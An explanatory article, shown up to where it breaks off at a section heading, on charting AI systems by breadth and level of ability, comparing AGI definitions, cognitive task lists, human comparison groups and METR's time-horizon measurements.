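# Breadth and level of AI ability: locating AGI, transformative AI and threat models on a two-axis chart

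## Breadth and level as two separate measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do and in how well they do each one. Some researchers plot these two measures on separate axes of a chart, while popular accounts often merge them into a single scale from "narrow" through "human-level" to "superhuman" AI. A two-axis chart makes it easier to compare three terms that writers on AI use loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains, and transformative AI is AI whose effects on society compare with those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The chart can also show the dangers that people expect from AI, some of which may come from systems that fit none of the three terms.

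### Why a single scale fails

A chess engine is a program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. The best engines play better than any human, but they can't do anything else, even talk about chess. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call them "silent experts" because the engine they worked with outputs only a preference among the legal moves and the odds of a win, draw or loss.

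A chatbot such as ChatGPT is roughly the opposite. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text of its own. It can discuss chess, translate the discussion into German and draft a letter about it, but it plays chess well below grandmaster level. Bhaskar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro play 32 games each against a set of chess engines, and estimated their ratings at 2071 and 2201 on the scale of the chess site Lichess. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on that scale. Such a grandmaster would take about 98% of the points against GPT-5.6-Sol and 95% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, by the usual formula for converting a rating gap into an expected result.

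Even chess involves more than one ability. The same researchers joined an engine to a small language model, and the combination reached a rating of 2697 while explaining its moves in prose. Its explanations scored 2.76 on a five-point scale for correct use of chess concepts, while GPT-5.6-Sol, a weaker player, scored 3.61. GPT-5.6-Sol was also the judge, so the comparison calls for some caution.

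AlphaFold, from the company DeepMind, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms in space from its sequence of amino acids. Determining a single structure in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. People usually describe AlphaFold as superhuman, but in a slightly different sense from a chess engine, which beats people at something they do themselves, because AlphaFold beat other research groups' methods at a task nobody does unaided.

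The ranking of these three systems on a single scale depends on what the scale measures. The engine and AlphaFold rank far above the chatbot on skill at their best task, but far below it on range. Averaging the two measures would give very different systems similar scores.

The chatbot is also hard to place on its own. Language models have reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a university programming contest, but they still fail at some things a child can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. One prompt includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every one of several tries and on close variants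 of the same prompt. The exam includes only prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once, so these figures overstate how often models fail easy questions in general, but they do show that such failures persisted into late 2026.

A single scale of ability works fairly well for people, which is probably why it seems natural. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on some cognitive tests usually did well on others. Somebody who can prove a theorem can almost certainly count mugs. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out that Spearman's finding describes a population of test-takers. It doesn't measure how general any one of them is, and AI systems do not form a natural population in which to look for the same pattern.

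They proposed measuring the two properties separately for each individual by plotting an agent's success rate, ψ(*h*), against the difficulty *h* of the problems. Capability is the area under that curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*. Generality depends on the curve's shape, and it is greatest when the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. On a test that involves continuing a series of letters, a human subject had lower capability than a machine but higher generality. On another benchmark, with results pooled over many runs, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability, contrary to the idea that people are general and machines are narrow. The two quantities varied independently in real data, although the results depend on how the experimenter defines difficulty.

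*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* (Expertium, May 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against drawings that put people and AI on one rising scale of intelligence. It gives the example of a Google model that could write code and text in dozens of languages but returned 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A commenter reported that a newer OpenAI model had managed the task. The commenter also raised a stronger objection, arguing that a single line describes the change well enough if AI goes from worse than people at almost everything to better than people at almost everything in under five years. Expertium replied that the line would still be a poor description.

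The commenter seems right about a picture that spans a century. But anyone who wants to know what could go wrong during the five years has to know which abilities come first, and a single line can't show that.

### Terms and axes

*Level* is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. *Breadth* is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a stated level. Other writers call level "performance", "depth" or "capability", and call breadth "generality". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "proficiency" and "versatility", and requires an AGI to match a well-educated adult in both.

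Breadth means little without a stated level. A chatbot, for example, has enormous breadth at the level of an unskilled adult but much less at the level of a specialist. A chart summarizes a system's *ability profile*, the full list of its levels on every task that someone has tested.

The chart's horizontal axis shows level of ability, and its vertical axis shows breadth. A chess engine belongs at the bottom right because it is very good at a single narrow task. An assistant that could handle a thousand simple errands but nothing difficult would sit at the top left. Superintelligence lies at the top right.

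A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Scores depend on the rule as well as the tasks. The 96% to 98% and the 85.8% above come from the same five models on the same exam, scored differently. A *threat model* is an account of how AI could cause serious harm, including the abilities it would need. For example, an AI that breaks into computer networks needs skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but doesn't need to write poetry. Because most threat models require only a few abilities, a system can have all the abilities one requires while its breadth is still modest.

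The most important property the two axes leave out is probably autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as one of five dimensions on which AI agents vary, along with others such as learning and the pursuit of goals. An owner can make a system more autonomous by giving it more permissions, without changing its abilities.

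### The Levels of AGI grid

The best-known attempt to separate breadth from level is *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023; presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024). The paper reviews nine earlier formulations of AGI and replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid. The grid's six rows are steps of performance, which correspond to level, and its two columns represent breadth. "Narrow" covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

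| Level | Cut-off | Narrow: examples from 2023 | General: examples from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software; a compiler | computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | toxicity detectors; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; PaLI, which answers questions about images; Watson; leading language models on some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding | none yet |
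| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and Dall-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess); AlphaGo (the game of Go) | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold; AlphaZero (board games); Stockfish (chess) | artificial superintelligence: none yet |

The examples are now dated, and the researchers called even the original placements approximate. Older summaries of the grid use Level 4's earlier name, "Virtuoso".

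From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's written English with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, not with that of everyone alive. They did not always apply this standard. They rated Dall-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, which is a far easier test than matching the 90th percentile of illustrators.

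A general system's level is the *minimum* it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI must perform at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Reaching Expert or Superhuman on some of those tasks does not raise its rating. Morris and colleagues judged the language models of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the models Level 1 overall.

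Suppose a system takes ten tests and scores at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on three, the 90th on two, the 60th on three and the 20th on two. It clears the Competent bar on eight tests and the Expert bar on five. The system is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging if "most" means nine in ten. Raising its three best results from the 99th percentile to beyond any human would not change the rating under either reading.

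Morris and colleagues acknowledged the first of these problems and did not fix the share of tasks a system must pass. They expected it to be very high, though probably below 100%, since people have general intelligence without being good at everything. They also left open which tasks belong on the list, and whether a general system must pass certain ones, such as learning a new skill, regardless of how it does on the rest.

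The second problem, that the rating misses peaks in ability, follows from the rule's purpose. A minimum over most tasks is a sensible way to judge whether a system is general, but a poor way to spot danger, because a single extreme ability can matter a great deal without changing the minimum. The paper partly addresses this by recommending that developers publish the mixture of levels behind a rating. It also warns that strong chemical engineering ability may be dangerous if it comes before sound ethical reasoning.

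Two columns are also very few for breadth. A self-driving car and a chess engine share the "narrow" column, although driving involves many tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property" and offers six steps instead of two columns. The steps are no ability in any domain (G.0), a single speciality (G.1), a family of related tasks (G.2), several different domains (G.3), most human cognitive domains (G.4) and all human cognitive domains (G.5). AlphaGo is at G.1, Waymo's self-driving cars are at G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 is at G.3.

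This is an improvement, but it still mixes level with breadth. The lower steps use the word "mastery", while ChatGPT-3.5 is rated G.3 because it can complete groups of tasks in different domains, with no percentile specified. This again puts a car that drives well and a chatbot that does many things passably on one scale. Fixing a level first and then counting the tasks done at that level avoids the problem. The invented system above reaches the 50th percentile on 80% of its tests, the 90th on 50% and the 99th on 30%. On a chart with continuous axes, these three figures form a line that falls from left to right, with the three outstanding abilities at its right-hand end.

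### Vaintrob's chart

The researcher Lizka Vaintrob posted a chart of this kind on 1 February 2025 in *Lizka's Quick takes*, her thread of short, informal notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. She wanted to know how quickly the world was approaching the kind of AI that worried her, but found the question hard to pin down. She thought this was probably because people conflate different kinds of very powerful AI and because benchmark results diverge from progress on the things that matter.

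Vaintrob addressed the first problem by separating the breadth of the leading models from how able they are "on some relevant capabilities". On her chart, ability increases to the right and breadth increases upward. She marked roughly where several definitions of powerful AI seemed to fall, drawing them as areas because a phrase such as "human-level AI" covers many possible systems. She noted that many people would draw a much narrower area for AGI, in different ways. The placements are her own quick judgements and aren't based on measurements. Her chart is less exact about level than Google DeepMind's grid but more flexible about breadth.

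She used the drawing mostly to ask where various threat models begin to apply and where transformative effects begin. Neither has to begin at the edge of the area marked AGI.

Vaintrob asked for the narrowest set of abilities that would capture nearly all the information relevant to risk. The horizontal axis would then measure average ability on that set, and the vertical axis would measure coverage of it. Chess or poetry would count only if they affected the risk. One candidate she offered was everything that AI research and development requires, though she wondered whether machine-learning engineering alone might do. The other was long-range planning together with technical skill. A commenter doubted that a set as small as coding would be enough, though the set he described was still small compared with "most cognitive tasks". He thought a system superhuman at writing AI software would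 also need roughly human ability at planning and deception before it became very dangerous.

She also tried to sketch how risk might rise as AI improves on one such set. She refused to use scores on particular benchmarks for the horizontal axis because, she argued, companies focus on benchmarks in ways that make them less meaningful. She preferred "fuzzier" milestones of real ability, but said she was very unsure which to choose or how far apart to space them. Measuring effects on the world instead would avoid some of these problems, but effects depend on much besides AI, and she thought it harder to find reliable early signs of them.

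In an aside, she wondered how much it would help to push AI further right along the bottom of the chart, towards systems that are superhuman at a few useful things, rather than upwards or diagonally. Some narrow abilities might help people deal with the risks from broader systems. A single scale from narrow to superhuman couldn't show this option, because every advance on it runs in the same direction.

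Turning a sketch like Vaintrob's into a chart that other people can check has to be done in a certain order. The first step is to choose the tasks, because "most tasks" has no meaning without a list. The next is to measure the system's level on each task. Breadth comes after level, because counting the tasks a system can do requires a level at which to count them. Once both axes are fixed, the definitions and threat models can be drawn as areas. The scores then need checking, in case a gain on a benchmark came from something other than a gain in the ability it stands for, before an actual system is placed on the chart.

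## Choosing the tasks and the people to compare against

Breadth is always measured over some list of tasks, and the choice of list can change the result a great deal. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. On an exam made up of just these questions, a model that got all the law questions and half the chemistry questions right would score 93%, while a model that got all the chemistry questions and half the law questions right would score 57%. A plain average over the questions gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry, though few people think law counts for that much more.

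"Human level" is just as loose until someone says which humans.

### Three kinds of task list

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets out three kinds of list: cognitive abilities, practical skills and deployed impacts.

A cognitive list has entries such as reasoning, memory and world knowledge. Psychologists have already sorted abilities this way, and their leading schemes have only ten to twenty main headings, few enough to fit on one chart. Such a list suits researchers and people in the industry who want to track progress towards AGI. But because it is based on human abilities, it has no heading for a skill that no human has, so AlphaFold would barely register on it. Research also hasn't established that an AI system with a high score for, say, working memory will do well at a real job, so the score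 is of little use to a minister or a customer.

A list of practical skills covers things like writing, coding, mathematics and creativity. It helps customers see whether a system suits a job and companies see which products to build. Many benchmarks already test these skills, so this list is the quickest to fill in. But it is hard to decide how many skills to include. The US government's occupational database has 232 work activities, and the European Commission's has about 14,000 skills. A chart of 14,000 skills would be too large to take in, and anyone who shortens the list has to justify the cuts. Skills also differ between cultures and change over time, and AI may speed up that change by altering what schools teach and what employers want.

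Deployed impacts are the tasks for which people use AI, weighted by how much they use it or what the work is worth. Policymakers may find this the most useful of the three, since it deals with effects on the economy. But the value of a task varies with time and place. A task also appears on the list only after people start using AI for it, and that delay is a serious fault in a chart meant to warn of danger.

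The same development can look different on different lists. If AI were getting better at AI research, Morris and colleagues would expect a spike in coding on a list of practical skills, and a spike in learning how to acquire new abilities on a cognitive list. Vaintrob wanted to start from what could go wrong, which none of the three lists does. The list of practical skills probably comes closest, because one can pick out the skills that a particular threat model requires. A cognitive list is better for judging how general a system is.

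### Two cognitive lists

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They mainly used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The map has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated items, at the bottom.

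The definition uses ten broad abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving unfamiliar problems
- working memory, for holding and changing information in mind
- long-term memory storage, for keeping new information
- long-term memory retrieval, for recalling stored knowledge quickly and without making things up
- visual processing
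- auditory processing
- speed at simple tasks

A tester might ask a system to list uses for a pencil, find the way through a maze or say which of two notes is higher. The definition describes the tasks but doesn't specify the exact questions, so testers can use the best tests available at the time. This also means that two testers may give the same system different scores.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, lists ten "faculties" drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.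 The researchers expect a system that is weak in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, though they say this still needs testing.

| | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | no heading; the nearest test is whether the system makes up facts | a faculty, covering knowledge of one's limits, well-judged confidence and noticing errors |
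| Social ability | spread over general knowledge, visual processing and reasoning | a faculty, including cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception |
| Attention | comes in only through reasoning and working memory | a faculty |
| Mathematics, reading and writing | two of the ten headings | parts of other faculties |
| Speed | one of the ten headings | a separate measurement, since it depends partly on hardware |
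| Bodily movement | left out | part of generation |

The difference over metacognition matters in practice. Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right, but only one can tell which of its answers are probably wrong. With that model, a user can check the doubtful answers and trust the rest. Burnell and colleagues' list gives the two models different profiles, while the other list may not.

For social ability, *A Definition of AGI* checks whether a system can read facial expressions or work out what someone else believes, but it doesn't list persuasion. Burnell and colleagues list both persuasion and deception, and note that both could count as harmful. On a chart that uses their list, a system can, oddly, gain breadth by getting better at lying.

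They also propose testing systems in three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks vary in format and difficulty, and they are "held out", meaning that the developers keep them private so that no system can have seen the answers in training. An outside party checks both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Third, the testers draw a profile showing the percentage of people the system beat on each faculty. A system might beat 95% of them on memory and 30% on attention.

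So far this is mostly a plan. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework in March 2026 and launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of five of its ten faculties, the ones where the gap in testing was largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Do human tests work on machines?

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop using human tests to measure human traits in AI. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died.

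Their argument rests on how psychologists build a test. In a simple version, a person's score on question *i* is

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

where ξ is the ability in question, α<sub>i</sub> is a baseline for that question, λ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the answer depends on the ability, and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise. Psychologists estimate α and λ from a sample of people. The test works equally well for another group only if members of that group with the same ability have the same spread of scores, a condition called measurement invariance. Repeating 30 digits takes an exceptional memory in a person. A language model with the digits in its input can copy them out, so the same score means something else.

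Most of the direct evidence concerns personality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three language models given a standard personality questionnaire tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. Their answers also did not group into the five traits that organize human answers. These results carry over only in part to ability tests, where a habit of agreeing does less harm because the questions have right answers.

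*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) provides some evidence about abilities by treating 19 language models as test-takers and five benchmarks as their tests. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 60% in people. The models' figure is inflated because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so it is weak evidence that their abilities are more closely correlated than ours. On a set of four benchmarks, the single factor's share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun training models to reason at length. The later group had only four models, so the fall is only suggestive.

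Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can estimate a person's other abilities from a few tests. In AI, the correlations between abilities may shift whenever training methods change, so it is safer to test every ability that matters.

The criticism weakens a two-axis chart less than it weakens claims about machine intelligence. A chart can record that a system got through a maze without assuming that it has the human ability the maze was designed to test. Burnell and colleagues take roughly this view, since their list covers what a system can accomplish and leaves open how. Still, they label the results "memory" and "reasoning", and many readers will take those words in the human sense. Sühr and colleagues have the same worry about professional exams. Reports that a model did well on the bar exam encourage people to trust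 it as they would a lawyer, and a federal judge in Wyoming has sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI made up.

### Which people?

The Levels of AGI grid compares AI with unskilled people and then with skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues instead propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (finishing high school in the United States). They want a wide range of people who also have the knowledge that real work requires, which people usually gain through schooling.

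*A Definition of AGI* compares AI with a "well-educated adult", but a full score requires mastery of everything on its list, which few graduates have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions, rates this one highly for specifying its comparison group precisely. That rating seems generous, because the label suggests a much lower standard than a full score requires.

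The choice of tasks and comparison group can move a system from above human level to below it. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for one system on four tasks, with the median score of each group of people.

| Task | System | People with no training in the task | Adults with secondary education | Adults with the skill | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find security flaws in a program | 40 | 2 | 5 | 35 | 70 |
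| Translate a letter from German | 75 | 5 | 10 | 80 | 95 |
| Summarize a news article | 55 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Count the objects in a photograph | 80 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The system beats untrained people on three of the four tasks, adults with secondary education on two, adults with the skill on one, and experts on none. Its breadth "at human level" is therefore 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%, depending on the comparison group.

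For rare skills, a representative sample of adults is as weak a comparison as the one behind Dall-E 2's Expert rating, because even a very high percentile can mislead. If only 2% of adults have a skill, a system at the 99th percentile of all adults only matches the median practitioner, which is "Competent" on the Levels of AGI grid.

However, the median is a demanding standard when applied to a whole list of faculties. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. The true share is higher because the faculties are related, but it must still be well below half. Nobody would meet the stricter standard of being an expert at everything.

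Researchers can also easily switch comparison groups without noticing. Morris and colleagues illustrate their method with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 13.2 on a mathematics contest where the human average was 6.24, and 41% on a set of visual puzzles where the human average was 64.2%. The model looks far better than people at mathematics and well below them at puzzles. But the mathematics group consists of contest entrants, whom the researchers treat as experts, while the puzzle group is meant to represent people in general. If both scores were compared with the general public's, the gap between the model's two abilities would be even wider. These figures were only an illustration, but a finished chart should use one group throughout or mark where it changes.

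For assessing risk, skilled adults or experts are usually the better comparison. In cybersecurity, for example, Morris and colleagues would compare a system with expert programmers. An average adult's ability matters little there, because an average adult couldn't carry out a cyberattack.

### Physical tasks

Like the Levels of AGI grid, *A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical abilities such as movement and touch, because it is meant to measure a mind and not the quality of its sensors or motors. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or a robot but leave touch and smell for later versions.

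The choice of tasks can have a large effect on breadth. An assistant that passes 16 of 20 office tasks has a breadth of 80%. If we add ten physical tasks, such as folding laundry, and it fails them all, its breadth drops to 53% even though the assistant hasn't changed. Physical tasks belong on the list if the question is whether AI could replace human labour in general, but not if the question is whether it could break into a bank's computers.

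### A model, a system or a collection of services

A language model on its own only produces output from input. The products people use add standing instructions, a search engine, somewhere to run code and often notes from earlier sessions. A tester has to decide how much of this to include.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the software and tools around the model. Developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together, the parts may not be separable, and a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to how the product behaves. The researchers admit that this approach has drawbacks. A model seems to become more intelligent when someone writes better software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. If the system can go online, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of web searching. They say the people in the comparison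 should at least get the same tools.

*A Definition of AGI* treats many such aids as ways of hiding a weakness. Developers give a model a huge working memory because it can't store anything for long, and a search engine because it misremembers facts. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, would retest systems after a delay and without such aids. Such retesting makes sense for memory but is less obviously useful for reasoning, since a model that hasn't changed should reason equally well after a delay.

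For a chart about risk, testing the whole system seems right, because anyone who uses AI to do harm will give it whatever tools help. The bare model's score is still useful because it can show which weaknesses the tools compensate for.

Test results can also depend on who writes the prompts. If an expert has to split a job into steps and write careful instructions for each, the result reflects the expert's ability as well as the system's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticizes the definition based on human tests for not stating whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

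Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, attributes general intelligence to a large collection of services rather than a single system. Each service does a bounded job, such as translation. He calls this model comprehensive AI services. He pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor, and broader services cover larger parts. A gap is a task that no service can do yet. When a request falls into a gap, other services develop a new one to fill it, which takes time and computing power the first time. Drexler suggests matching requests with services by representing both as long lists of numbers, arranged so that a request lands near the services that suit it. The retailer Alibaba was already recommending products this way, at a scale of billions of items and customers.

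Drexler argues that such a collection is general AI if it is well integrated and can keep extending itself, even without a single agent in charge. On a two-axis chart, each narrow service would sit near the bottom and the whole collection near the top.

Companies now train one large model on general data and adapt it to many uses, so a typical AI service is far broader than the tiles Drexler seems to have had in mind. But these models also use narrower tools and work together, so it is still unclear what should count as one system.

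Having many services doesn't make a collection broad. A chess engine, AlphaFold and a translation program can do three tasks between them, but they can't translate a Russian paper about a protein and then predict the protein's structure unless a person or another program divides up the job and passes the results along. A fair test would send every task to the collection through a single interface and count only those it completes without the user choosing a service. Bhaskar and colleagues joined a chess engine to a language model, and the combined system could pass such a test on explaining a move, which the engine alone could not.

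## Measuring the level of an ability

After choosing the tasks and the people to compare against, an evaluator needs a unit for how well a system does each task. Writers on AI mostly use five units, which work quite differently once a system is better than every human.

| Unit | Meaning | When a system passes every human |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | share of a fixed set of questions the system gets right | rises until it reaches 100%, then stops |
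| Percentile | share of a group of people the system beats | stays at 100 |
| Standard deviations from the human mean | gap between the system and the average person, divided by the typical spread among people | goes on rising, with no people at that height to give the number a meaning |
| Task length | how long skilled people take over the tasks the system can do | goes on rising for as long as somebody can finish the tasks |
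| Cost | budget up to which the system is a better buy than a person | has no upper limit once the system is the better buy at every budget |

The Levels of AGI grid uses percentiles of human performance, which are easy to explain but can't distinguish between two systems that both beat everyone. The percentage of test questions answered correctly can distinguish between them, if the test has questions hard enough that neither system gets them all right.

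Standard deviations depend on how human scores are spread, although they seem to avoid both limits. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about one person alive is more than 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, so placing a system at 10 means extrapolating from the curve, no longer comparing the system with people. The unit also exaggerates gaps on tasks that nearly everyone does equally well. Suppose people average 95 out of 100 at counting objects, with a standard deviation of 2. A system that scores 85 is then five standard deviations below the mean, even though it usually counts correctly.

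Competitive games have ratings, and chess engines can keep raising theirs by playing each other long after surpassing humans. But even ratings eventually work less well. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, points out that the best engines would endlessly draw from the normal starting position, so tournaments start them from unbalanced ones. Most work has no opponent, which is one reason researchers turned to time as a measure.

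### From t-AGI to time horizons

The researcher Richard Ngo proposed measuring general ability by the time people need to do a task. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it outperforms, on most tasks, most human experts who have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would beat experts at tasks like looking up a fact or answering a short question, while a one-month AGI would have to beat them at month-long projects. The definition covers both axes of the chart, since *t* sets the level and "most tasks" sets the breadth.

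In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cite Ngo's proposal but measure something narrower. Most of their tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Ngo would compare an AI's work with what an expert produces in an hour, while METR tests whether the AI can complete a task that takes a person an hour.

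The study started with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems that should take an expert about eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, ideally by a factor of 30. A computer scores every attempt.

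The researchers then timed skilled people, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, over more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who succeeded at it.

Next, AI agents tried the same tasks. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run commands and see the results. The researchers recorded how often each agent succeeded, and gave less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

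Finally, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)</sup>)

Here *t* is the task's length, measured as the time a human takes to do it, and the slope β sets how fast the success rate falls each time that length doubles. The agent's 50% *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

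If an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, its 80% horizon is about 2 hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of about 5. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same factor in their real data. The agent would still succeed on 35% of 20-hour tasks, because its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer.

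The curve also gives this agent a 99% horizon of about three minutes, but that figure is much less trustworthy because, as Lewis notes, METR's fitted curves overestimate how often models succeed on short tasks. Direct testing is a better way to check for near-perfect reliability.

### The latest readings

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's measurements as of 20 November 2026. Public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Kwa and colleagues had found that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a little over threefold a year.

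The table shows some earlier readings. The first five come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated older models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Error range |
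|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to 167 in about nine and a half months, reaching that length in the autumn of 2027.

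The estimated doubling time depends on which tasks and years are included. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The November figure of about 110 days is between the two newer estimates, so it isn't evidence on its own that progress has sped up this year.

These horizons are for one kind of work. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons can differ by a large factor between domains, and that even within software, models do worse on "messier" tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, including novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes while the agent works.

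The November update also included work that a computer can't easily score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its staff judge the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. METR's Matt Putz still expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

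The 27-hour figure can also be too low for some tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a March 2026 post by a METR researcher, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, though imperfectly. These very well-specified jobs would take a person weeks or months, and the agents did better on them than their measured horizons suggested.

A system has different time horizons for different kinds of tasks, so anyone charting its level should specify which one they used. A 27-hour horizon on checkable software tasks is weak evidence of the same system's level at negotiation.

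### Unrealistic tasks and unusual people

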